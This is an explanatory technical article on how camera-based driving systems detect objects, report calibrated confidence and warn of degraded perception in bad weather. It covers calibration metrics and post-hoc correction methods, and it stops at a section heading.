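# Calibrated confidence and self-reported loss of performance in the vision systems of autonomous vehicles

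## What a camera-based driving system detects and what it can report

A camera-based driving system controls a car, or helps a person control it, using images of the road. Its core is a trained model, called a detector, that finds objects in a camera image and draws a box around each. The system can also report a number for its confidence in each detection, and warn when its perception is worse than usual, for instance in rain or fog. The numbers go mostly to other software in the car, and the warnings mostly to people, who may have to slow down or take the wheel.

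### From the image to the driving decision

Suppose a car's front camera captures a street with pedestrians, a cyclist and some parked vans. The detector turns this image, or frame, into a list of candidate boxes, each with a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The list can contain thousands of boxes, according to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), which applies the same kind of model to runways.

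Many of these candidates are near-duplicates, because the detector places a cluster of boxes a few pixels apart around a single pedestrian. The software usually removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression. When two boxes overlap by more than a set amount, it keeps the one with the higher score and deletes the other. This can delete a correct box in a crowd, because two people walking side by side also produce overlapping boxes. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues that such fixed rules often delete valid detections or keep false ones because they don't account for how densely objects stand and how far one hides another. Some newer detectors skip this step, including models in the widely used YOLO family. YOLOv10 dropped it in 2024, and the latest model, described in *YOLO26* (2026), outputs a single box per object directly.

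The software then discards every box with a confidence score below the operating threshold. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) uses the word "predictions" only for the boxes that remain. The rest of the car receives no information about an object whose box was discarded.

A flat rectangle doesn't give enough information for driving, so driving models also estimate each object's position in space and its motion. In *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression*, each detection consists of eleven numbers: three for the position of the object's centre, three for its size, one for the direction it faces, two for its velocity along the ground, one for its class and one for the confidence score.

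The next component, the tracker, links the boxes in one frame to those in the frame before. In the sequence described in *A Hybrid Approach To Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking* (2023), a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion, predicts where each known object should be in the new frame, and the tracker matches these predictions to the new boxes. A box that matches no prediction may show an object that has just entered the scene. A known object that matches no box may have left the scene, or the detector may have missed it in this frame.

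Classical trackers use only the boxes above the threshold. *ByteTrack* (2021) introduced a second matching round, in which the tracker tries to match objects left unmatched by the first to low-score boxes. A pedestrian whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 after stepping half behind a van can stay on the list this way. The scores can also feed a running estimate of whether an object exists. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) describes a tracker in which each new score raises or lowers this estimate, and the tracker drops the object once the estimate falls below a limit.

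The planning software receives the tracked objects, including any errors in them, and chooses a path and a speed. In an example from *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the detector labelled a pedestrian at the side of a road as a cyclist, with a confidence score of 0.1185. A planner that accepted the label would predict that the person would move at a cyclist's speed.

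### Correct boxes, false alarms and misses

To count a detector's errors, testers compare its boxes with the "ground truth", the correct boxes for the real objects in each image. They measure the overlap as intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detected box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. By the common standard, which *An Optimized YOLOv5 Based Approach For Real-time Vehicle Detection At Road Intersections* (2025) applies to vehicles, a box counts as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5 and as a false alarm otherwise. If the detected box were 20 pixels off, the overlap would be 0.33, and the tester would record a false alarm and, unless another box fitted better, a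 missed pedestrian.

Three ratios follow from these counts. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The miss rate is the share that it does not find, or one minus recall. Imagine a frame with ten pedestrians, for which the software could use either of two operating thresholds:

| Operating threshold | Boxes kept | Correct | False alarms | Pedestrians missed | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
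|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 88% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 90% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold lets the detector find two more pedestrians but also adds two false alarms. The detector produces no box for the tenth pedestrian at any score, so it misses that person at every threshold.

Where to set the threshold depends on what each error costs. A false alarm can make a car brake for nothing, while a miss can kill someone, and *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) accordingly advises developers of such vehicles to look more to recall. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) turns the trade-off into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a box with a given score is correct, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of accepting a false box and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of rejecting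 a true one. The cheapest threshold is the lowest score at which

*p* / (1 − *p*) ≥ *C*<sub>FP</sub> / *C*<sub>FN</sub>.

If rejecting a true box is nine times as bad as accepting a false one, the right-hand side is 1/9, and the software should keep any box with at least a 10% chance of being correct. The formula requires a probability, and a confidence score is one only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of boxes scored 0.8 are correct. The relation between score and probability can also change with distance, in which case the best score threshold differs for distant and nearby pedestrians.

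Most systems use a fixed confidence threshold, as *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) notes. The paper proposes adjusting the threshold to the quality of each image. An image of borderline quality gets a threshold of 0.5 and a worse one gets a lower value, so the system misses fewer people but raises more false alarms.

Research papers usually summarise a detector's performance in one figure, mean average precision, which combines its results over many thresholds. A car on the road uses only the threshold its makers chose, and a detector with a good average can still miss too many pedestrians at that threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews the work of Oksuz and colleagues, who therefore argue that a deployed detector must be judged at its operating threshold.

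### What weather and light do to the image

Raindrops in the air scatter and refract light, which dims and distorts patches of the background, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). A drop on the lens changes the focus and blurs part of the picture. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) reports that one such drop can be enough to disable even a high-resolution camera. Snowflakes and hailstones also briefly block parts of the view, and hail can damage the lens.

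Fog affects the whole image more or less evenly. Its droplets scatter light from an object out of the camera's line of sight and scatter daylight into it, so contrast falls with distance and far objects fade into grey first. Moisture can also condense on the lens, which makes even near objects look dull.

Glare is the opposite problem, too much light. A low sun can shine straight into the camera. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) distinguishes this from indirect glare, which overexposes a region of the image and can make lane markings there impossible to detect. A pixel at maximum brightness holds no information about the paint for later processing to recover.

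In darkness the sensor collects too little light, and headlights help only in the area they illuminate. The camera can expose each frame for longer, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify the weak signal, which adds random speckle.

*Perception and Sensing* reports a test in which Reway and colleagues ran real cameras in a loop with a simulated environment and found that the detection miss rate rose by up to 40% at night or in fog. The test is at least five years old, and a current detector might well do better, but the image would still lack the same information. Adding a second type of sensor does not fully solve the problem. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, also returns noisy or incomplete data when rain, snow or fog scatters the pulses.

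### Three kinds of report and who receives them

A confidence score applies to one object in one frame. The tracker and the planning software normally use these scores many times a second, without any person seeing them. However, *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics* proposes using low scores to alert a driver that the system may be failing. In military use, a soldier may see the score on a screen next to a possible target and have to decide how much to trust it.

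A degradation warning is a message that the system's sensing as a whole has become worse, for example because dirt covers a camera or visibility is poor. It normally goes to the driver, as with the messages that Tesla's cars display, but the car's own software can use the same information. UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle standards for many countries, sets rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The regulation defines a "self-check" that continuously tests for failures and for the distance at which the sensors can reliably recognise a target. It also limits the speed at which the system may be active according to the capability of the sensors and the conditions around the car, so a system in fog should slow down even if nobody reads the warning.

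A request for help goes further, because someone has to act on it. Inside a car, it is a takeover request, a signal for the person in the vehicle to start driving. UNECE calls this a "transition demand" and lists bad weather among the unplanned events that require one. A driverless vehicle can instead send a question to a remote assistant, as Waymo's cars do. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of legal and technical terms, describes this person as someone who supplies information or advice while the automated system continues driving. A remote driver, by contrast, does at least part of the driving from a distance.

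All these people are operators in the broad sense that they act on what the system reports. Statutes use the term in other ways. In Texas, for example, the legal operator of a car in automated mode is the driving system.

### Who has to act

How a person must respond to a system's report depends on how much of the driving the car does. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns the levels by the roles that the design gives the human and the system, regardless of what either does in practice, so a driver who stops watching the road still counts as the driver.

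At Levels 1 and 2 (driver assistance), the system steers, controls the speed or does both, and the driver must watch the road throughout. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, leaves responsibility with the driver at all times and states that such a system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions. A degradation warning at these levels therefore helps a driver who should already be watching the road, and who must still act if fog sets in and no warning appears.

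At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving within set conditions, and the person may attend to something else until a takeover request arrives. According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), the handover is not immediate, so an inattentive driver has some time to get ready. If the driver does not respond, Regulation No. 157 requires the car to carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", an automatic procedure that can bring it to a stop. The request is very important at this level because a person who has been reading has few other signs that they need to take over.

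From Level 4 upwards, the system never relies on a driver to take over. Within its intended conditions it has to handle its own problems, even if someone is sitting behind a steering wheel. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), make the same distinction. According to AUTOCRYPT, a security company, in *The UN GTR for ADS*, they separate features that need a "fallback user", a person ready to resume control on request, from features that do not. The rules require the fallback user to be in the vehicle, so a remote operator cannot fill that role. A remote assistant can advise a driverless car that meets a bank of fog, but the car has to slow down or stop safely by itself, even if the advice comes late.

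## What it means for a confidence score to be calibrated

A detector's scores are calibrated when, across many boxes with the same score, the share that are correct matches that score. Nobody can check this from a single box, because that box is either correct or wrong.

### The definition, and what counts as correct

The definition comes from classifiers, models that give a whole image one label and draw no boxes. Let *ŷ* be the label that the model chooses, *y* the true label and *p̂* the model's confidence. The classifier is calibrated if

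P(*ŷ* = *y* | *p̂* = *p*) = *p* for every *p* from 0 to 1.

In words, among all the images that get confidence *p*, the share with the right label is *p*.

A detector can choose the right class and still put the box in the wrong place, so its definition needs a rule for what counts as correct. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, use a variable *m*, which is 1 if the box has the right class and overlaps a real object by more than a chosen minimum, and 0 otherwise. A detector is then perfectly calibrated if

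P(*m* = 1 | *p̂* = *p*, *ŷ* = *y*, *r̂* = *r*) = *p*

for every score *p*, class *y* and box *r*, where *r* stands for the box's position and size. This is a strict demand. Of the boxes scored 0.9, 90% must be correct among small boxes at the edge of the image as well as among large ones in the middle. The probability on the left is the detector's precision. Recall could not take its place, because a missed object has no score to compare with anything.

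The tester chooses the minimum overlap, and the measured calibration depends on that choice. A pedestrian's box with an overlap of 0.6 is correct if the tester requires 0.5 but a false alarm if the tester requires 0.75. A stricter requirement therefore lowers the precision without changing the scores. When Küppers and colleagues tested the detector Faster R-CNN on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, its calibration error was 19.2% at a required overlap of 0.6 and 32.5% at 0.75. A claim that a detector is calibrated therefore means little without the required overlap. Tests of detectors that place objects in three dimensions often use distance instead. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) matches boxes to real objects by the distance between their centres.

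### Measuring the error

To measure how far a detector is from calibrated, testers sort its boxes into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the precision. They often plot this as a reliability diagram, with score on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. The bars of a calibrated detector end on the diagonal, while bars that end below it show overconfidence and bars that end above it show underconfidence.

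Here is a made-up diagram with three bins, written out as a table. It covers 1,000 boxes of one class.

| Scores in the bin | Boxes | Average score | Correct | Precision | Gap | Average overlap of the correct boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 500 | 0.20 | 125 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 200 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 300 | 0.90 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

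Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure for classifiers, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n*<sub>*b*</sub> / *N*) × |accuracy(*b*) − average confidence(*b*)|,

where *n*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *N* the total. The detection version, D-ECE, has precision in place of accuracy:

D-ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n*<sub>*b*</sub> / *N*) × |precision(*b*) − average confidence(*b*)|.

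For the table this gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9%. (Küppers and colleagues, who introduced D-ECE, also sort the boxes by position and size. Later papers mostly sort by score alone.)

The measured error depends on the number of bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. If all 1,000 boxes went into one bin, the average score would be 0.47 and the precision 0.43, and the error would shrink from 9% to 4%. If the bins are many and narrow, each holds too few boxes to measure precision reliably. Scores also cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves few boxes in the middle bins. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) therefore also reports a version of the error whose bins adapt to how the scores are spread.

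D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the overlap requirement like one that fits perfectly. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, object that two detectors can have equal precision and place their boxes with very different accuracy. Their localisation-aware error, LaECE, compares the score with precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes, and averages the result over the *K* classes so that common ones do not dominate:

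LaECE = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n*<sub>*bk*</sub> / *N*<sub>*k*</sub>) × |average confidence(*b*, *k*) − precision(*b*, *k*) × average overlap(*b*, *k*)|.

In the example, the targets become 0.15 (0.25 × 0.60), 0.28 and 0.60. The gaps are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.30, and LaECE is 15.9%. The lowest bin, which was underconfident under D-ECE, is overconfident under LaECE.

Lowering D-ECE can raise LaECE. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) adjusted one detector's scores to minimise D-ECE, which fell from 12.8% to 0.9% while LaECE rose from 13.2% to 16.3%. They prefer a measure that depends more on location than LaECE does. In their example, the box around a car has an overlap of 0.48. If the required overlap is 0.5, the ideal score under LaECE is 0, as if there were no car. They drop the requirement and compare each score directly with the overlap,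 so the ideal score is 0.48.

A confidence score that reflects both whether an object is present and how well its box fits gives a planner more information about the quality of the box, but it is harder for a person to interpret. A score of 0.6 could belong to a definite pedestrian with a loose box or a doubtful one with a tight box. Scores that match precision at a modest overlap threshold are more useful for judging whether a pedestrian is there at all.

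### Uncertainty about where the object is

A detector can also report its uncertainty about position separately, as an estimate with a spread. If it places a pedestrian 20 metres ahead with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and its errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval runs from about 19 to 21 metres. The share of such intervals that contain the true position is called the coverage. The intervals are calibrated if their coverage matches the stated probability at every level, so that 95% of the 95% intervals and half of the 50% intervals contain the true position.

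Beemelmanns and colleagues summarise the mismatch as the miscalibration area. They divide each position error by the standard deviation that the detector stated for it, and count how many of the results fall inside the normal distribution's limits for a level *p*. This gives the actual coverage *c*(*p*), and the area between actual and stated coverage is

MCA = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> |*c*(*p*) − *p*| d*p*.

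A perfectly calibrated detector has a miscalibration area of zero. If a detector's predicted standard deviations are half the real ones, its 95% intervals contain the true position only 67% of the time, its 50% intervals only 26%, and the miscalibration area is about 0.20. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured an area of 0.044 for the position of the object's centre, using a camera-based detector trained to predict its own standard deviations. They included only boxes that match a real object, so the figure does not reflect false alarms.

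### Calibrated and useless

A detector can have calibrated scores and still lack discrimination, the ability to score correct boxes higher than wrong ones. If 70% of a detector's boxes are correct and it gives every box a score of 0.7, its D-ECE is zero, but the scores are useless for choosing which boxes to keep because any threshold keeps either all of them or none. Position intervals can fail in the same way. A detector that gives every object the same wide interval can have perfect coverage without showing which positions to doubt.

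Scores can also separate correct boxes from wrong ones well and still be poorly calibrated. A detector that scores every correct box 0.4 and every wrong one 0.3 separates them perfectly, but a planner that treats the scores as probabilities and requires at least 0.5 would discard them all. Mean average precision does not reflect this fault because it depends only on the order of the scores. In *Beyond Classification* (2023), two detectors had the same average precision on medium-sized objects, but one was better calibrated. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor separation. A function that raises or lowers scores without changing their order can correct them after training, and Kuzucu and colleagues prefer such functions for that reason. These functions cannot make the scores better at separating correct boxes from wrong ones.

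Proper scoring rules measure both qualities. A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty once the answer is known, and it is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability. The simplest is the Brier score, (*p* − *m*)², where *m* is again 1 for a correct box and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a detector gives a group of boxes the score *p* and a share *q* of them is correct. The average penalty is

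*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the squared calibration error, which is zero only when the score *p* equals *q*, the share of boxes in the group that are correct. The term *q*(1 − *q*) depends on discrimination. It is largest when half the boxes in the group are correct and zero when all or none are.

The detector that scores everything 0.7 has a Brier score of 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Another detector has the same overall precision but scores half its boxes 0.95 and half 0.45, with 95% and 45% of them correct, respectively. It is just as well calibrated, but its Brier score is about 0.15. The detector with scores of 0.4 and 0.3 gets 0.28, all of it from miscalibration, so a simple correction of its scores would reduce the Brier score to zero. The total Brier score therefore should not be read as a calibration error. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum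 Suppression?* makes the same point about another proper scoring rule, negative log likelihood. Developers often use it to fit corrections, and it reaches its minimum only when there is no miscalibration, but it does not measure calibration error directly.

### Clear weather and rain

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.9, and the tester knows what the weather was when the camera took each image.

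| Weather | Boxes scored 0.9 | Correct | Precision | Score minus precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 837 | 93% | −3 points |
| Rain | 100 | 63 | 63% | +27 points |
| Together | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

Over all 1,000 boxes the score is exactly right. In rain it is 27 points too high, so 37 boxes in 100 are false where the score implies 10. This error doesn't show in the total because only one-tenth of the boxes are in rain. For the other nine-tenths the score is 3 points too low, and the errors cancel. If the tester measured the size of the error separately for each kind of weather and then averaged over all the boxes, the result would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 27 = 5.4 points instead of zero.

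The agreement also depends on what share of the boxes comes from rain. If that share is *w*, the precision of boxes scored 0.9 is 0.93 − 0.30*w*, which equals 0.9 only when *w* is 10%. In a city where 40% of the boxes come from rain, the same detector would have a precision of 0.81 at that score. A claim that a detector is calibrated is therefore complete only if it specifies the population of images it applies to.

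Real data show similar gaps, though not always in the same direction. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a model that turns a detector's outputs into probabilities, with an average error of only 0.11 percentage points on new images from the driving dataset that supplied its training data. On fog images from another dataset, 17% of the boxes were real where the model put the chance at 9.1%. The scores there were too low, so bad weather does not always make a system overconfident. (The fog images also came from other cameras and places, so fog may not be the only cause.)

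Boxes can be grouped by position as well as by weather. Küppers and colleagues found that one detector's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping into the road first appears. In an example they constructed, a correction that accounted for position fitted the scores much better across the image than one that ignored it, yet its ordinary ECE was worse, at 2.2% against 1.1%. *Can We Trust You?* (2019) cautions that a correction to a lidar detector's position estimates, when fitted to a whole dataset, does not guarantee that each detection is better calibrated.

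A manufacturer can use the whole year's mix of weather to predict how many false boxes its cars will produce in a year. A driver, a remote assistant or a soldier needs data from conditions like the present ones. Someone who drives through rain for an hour receives only boxes from the rain group, so for that driver 0.9 should be read as 0.63, even if scores were slightly low on last week's clear days. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that the images a car meets are not a random draw from the calibration data, because weather lasts for minutes and may be rare in those data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) defines success under distribution shift partly by the calibration error on the new data, and lists it as a requirement separate from finding the objects and telling them apart.

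Narrowing the population further, to rain at night and then to distant pedestrians in rain at night, soon leaves too little data. With 100 boxes from rain, the 63% has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small compared with the gap of 27 points. With 10 boxes, the standard error would be about 15 points. Küppers and colleagues divided score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height into five bins each, which gave 3,125 cells, and they ignored any cell with fewer than eight boxes. The useful population for an operator is probably the narrowest one that the system can recognise while driving and for which the tester has enough examples. Rain, fog and darkness are obvious candidates because they last and affect many boxes at once.

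### Why the operating threshold matters

The operating threshold also determines which boxes enter the average error, because boxes below it are discarded. Raising it can therefore change the error without changing how many of the boxes scored 0.9 are correct. In the three-bin example, the error was 9% over all the boxes. A threshold of 0.33 removes the lowest bin and raises the error to 13%, and a threshold of 0.67 raises it to 15%.

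This is easy to exploit by accident. Many detectors produce far more boxes than there are objects. Oksuz and colleagues counted an average of 86.4 boxes per image from one detector, on photographs that averaged 7.3 objects. Most of the surplus boxes have very low scores and are false, so they count as well calibrated. When Oksuz and colleagues added one-pixel dummy boxes with a score of 0, LaECE fell, although the detector had found nothing new. In the three-bin example, 1,000 such dummies would halve D-ECE to 4.5%.

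Changing the confidence threshold can reverse a comparison between detectors. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors on COCO, and the one with the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3 had the best at 0.7. Papers have commonly used 0.3 for every detector, which favours some of them because detectors spread their scores differently. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites examples in which the best threshold ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the detector and the data.

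A developer also can't simply choose the threshold with the lowest calibration error. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, show that this tends to favour discarding nearly all the boxes, because the usual measures don't penalise missed objects. They propose averaging a Brier score over the real objects instead of the boxes, so that an object without a box gets a penalty of 1.

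Kuzucu and colleagues set each detector's threshold with a separate measure that penalises false alarms, misses and badly placed boxes, then measure calibration on the boxes that remain. One detector finds 77.3% of objects with 89.9% precision, and its scores differ from the true overlaps by 19.3 points on average. These figures describe the detector as a user would run it. Beemelmanns and colleagues average the error over twelve thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60. This makes the comparison between methods fair, because no method can rank first on the strength of one favourable threshold, but a car with a fixed threshold may have a larger or smaller error than the average. A system that lowers its threshold when the image is poor needs a separate test at each threshold, with images from the conditions in which it would use that threshold.

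## Methods of calibration and how they hold up in bad weather

If a detector's scores do not match its precision, a developer can correct the scores after training, change the training, or average the outputs of several models. Correcting the scores afterwards, known as post-hoc calibration, takes the least computation and has done best in recent comparisons. It works reliably only if the images a car captures resemble those used to fit the correction, and rain or fog can make them differ.

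### Correcting scores after training

Just before it outputs a confidence score, a detector computes a logit, a number that can take any positive or negative value. The sigmoid function turns the logit *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.50, and a logit of 3.0 gives 0.95.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a temperature *T* before applying the sigmoid. With a temperature of 1.5, a logit of 3.0 becomes 2.0 and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.88. Temperatures above 1 move all scores towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence in high scores, and temperatures below 1 move scores away from 0.5.

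To choose the temperature, the developer runs the trained detector on labelled images that it did not see in training and marks each box as correct (*m* = 1) or wrong (*m* = 0). The best temperature is the one that minimises the negative log likelihood of the corrected scores *p*:

−Σ [*m* ln *p* + (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *p*)].

A temperature of 1.5 lowers the score of a box with a logit of 3.0 from 0.95 to 0.88. This reduces the box's contribution to the negative log-likelihood from 3.0 to 2.1 if the box is wrong, but raises it from 0.05 to 0.13 if the box is correct. For such boxes, this temperature therefore gives a lower total than no correction when more than about 8% of them are wrong. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) notes that finding the best temperature is a convex problem. The search is therefore quick, because an optimiser can't get stuck at a local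 minimum that isn't the best one.

Temperature scaling became popular through *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). They compared two classifiers, an old five-layer network and a 110-layer one, on small photographs from 100 classes. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. They suggest that once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by raising the confidence. In one training run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. A single temperature often corrected the miscalibration better than more complicated functions did. Guo and colleagues assumed that the calibration images and later images come from the same distribution, which is reasonable for a benchmark but not for a car that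 drives in changing weather.

Temperature scaling has another limit, which matters more for detectors than for classifiers. It always leaves a score of 0.5 where it is, so it can't help if only 38% of the boxes scored 0.5 are correct. Platt scaling adds a second parameter that shifts the logits:

*p* = σ(*az* + *b*).

The table compares the two methods on the same logits, using *T* = 1.5 for temperature scaling and *a* = 2/3 and *b* = −0.5 for Platt scaling.

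| Logit | Uncorrected score | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Temperature scaling raises the lowest score here, while Platt scaling lowers all three. Kuzucu and colleagues found that adding Platt scaling's shift to an otherwise identical correction reduced the mismatch between score and overlap from 10.6% to 9.6% on COCO and from 12.7% to 9.6% on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

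Isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula. It looks for the step function that fits the data best and never decreases as the score rises. Suppose the developer has 100 boxes at each of four scores:

| Uncorrected score | Correct boxes out of 100 | Score after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 39 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.80 |

The boxes scored 0.7 were correct less often than those scored 0.5. A calibration function that never decreases can't give the higher-scored boxes a lower confidence, so it gives both groups their joint precision of 42%. All these boxes then have the same score, and no threshold can separate them. This probably explains why mean average precision fell from 44.1 to 43.7 in one of the tests by Kuzucu and colleagues.

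Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, so it needs more parameters and more data. In a comparison by Beemelmanns and colleagues, temperature scaling had one parameter, Platt scaling two and isotonic regression 330. With separate corrections for ten classes of object, the numbers rose to 10, 20 and 1,364. A rare class may have too few boxes to fit a reliable step function, and Platt scaling is then safer.

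Küppers and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they made corrections depend on a box's position and size as well as its score. Histogram binning, which replaces every score in a bin with the precision measured there, usually did best when they used the score alone. Adding position and size created many more bins, and smooth functions with few parameters then did better.

Calibrating a detector takes more care than calibrating a classifier. A detector's many low-scoring boxes can dominate the fit, so Kuzucu and colleagues fit each correction only to boxes above a minimum score, which they choose separately for each class. They then choose a new operating threshold, because the correction changes the scale of the scores. For example, temperature scaling with *T* = 1.5 raises a score of 0.30 to 0.36, so a developer who kept the old threshold of 0.30 would unintentionally let more boxes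 through.

With these precautions, isotonic regression reduced the average mismatch between score and overlap in 14 very different detectors, from between 10.6% and 34.4% to between 6.7% and 8.9%. The worst detector, which was heavily overconfident, improved to 8.2% without retraining.

### Penalising miscalibration during training

A detector learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. Some researchers add a term to this loss that grows when confidence and correctness differ. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe one such method, TCD, which adds two penalties for each small batch of training images. The first is the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct labels. The second is the gap between each matched box's confidence and the box's overlap with the real object. Another method, BPC, compares confidence with a yes-or-no target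 that depends on whether the overlap exceeds a set minimum.

Cal-DETR calibrates a detector that refines each detection in several layers, each of which produces its own logits. If these logits vary a lot from layer to layer, the method lowers the final confidence. It also trains on mixtures of several objects' logits, with labels softened to match, which discourages extreme scores.

*Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023), which introduced BPC, reported lower calibration error than strong baselines on familiar and unfamiliar data. A year later, Kuzucu and colleagues showed that such comparisons had put post-hoc methods at a disadvantage, because earlier studies had used only temperature scaling and had fitted it on a different dataset from the one they tested on. On COCO, BPC reduced the D-ECE to 9.8% and Cal-DETR reduced it to 8.7%. Isotonic regression, fitted on images of the same kind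 as the test images, reduced it to 1.3%, and Platt scaling did slightly better.

Part of the apparent benefit on street scenes came from undertraining the ordinary detector. Earlier studies trained on Cityscapes for as many rounds as on COCO, although Cityscapes is about 40 times smaller. Under that schedule, the ordinary detector had an error of 13.8% and Cal-DETR had an error of 8.4%. With longer training on larger images, the ordinary detector's error fell to 2.9% and Cal-DETR's to 4.0%.

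*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies tiny people in infrared drone images, still argues for training losses, but only those that target a problem that rescaling the scores can't fix. Its example is the rule for deciding whether a predicted box is correct. Overlap measures become unreliable for very small objects, so a detector trained on the resulting labels learns from wrong targets. The paper treats overlap as stable for vehicle-mounted cameras, so this argument gives a carmaker little reason to prefer training losses.

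### Averaging several models

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, and its confidence is the average of their outputs. On a clear image, three networks might score a pedestrian 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94, for an average of 0.94. In heavy snow they might score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, for an average of 0.75. Developers hope the networks will agree on images like those in the training data and disagree on others, so that confidence falls automatically when conditions change.

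Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with one network. The software runs the same image through the network several times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and averages the results. This avoids training several networks but still multiplies the computation for each frame.

The best-known evidence for averaging comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which tested classifiers on photographs with 16 types of distortion at five levels each. Temperature scaling gave a low calibration error on mild distortions, but the error rose significantly on stronger ones. Ensembles held up best. Five models provided most of the benefit, although the error kept falling slightly up to 50. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the advantage didn't come merely from having more parameters.

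Detectors are harder to average because each model produces its own list of boxes, and the software must decide which boxes show the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried this with three-dimensional object detectors, using six models for the ensemble and six passes for dropout. They grouped nearby boxes of the same class, discarded boxes without a partner and averaged the rest. On ordinary images, the camera-based ensemble had a D-ECE of 9.1% and dropout 9.5%, against 8.6% for a single uncorrected model. The ensemble also lowered mean average precision from 38.3 to 33.2, which they attribute to the grouping step merging neighbouring traffic cones and barriers into one object. Doubling the number of models or passes did not help.

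This result is stronger evidence about merging boxes in crowded scenes than about ensembles in general. Since the comparison under bad conditions left out ensembles and dropout, it doesn't contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who found the largest advantage under strong distortion. A developer would still need a better way to merge boxes before that advantage could carry over to street scenes.

### Why a correction fitted in clear weather can fail in rain

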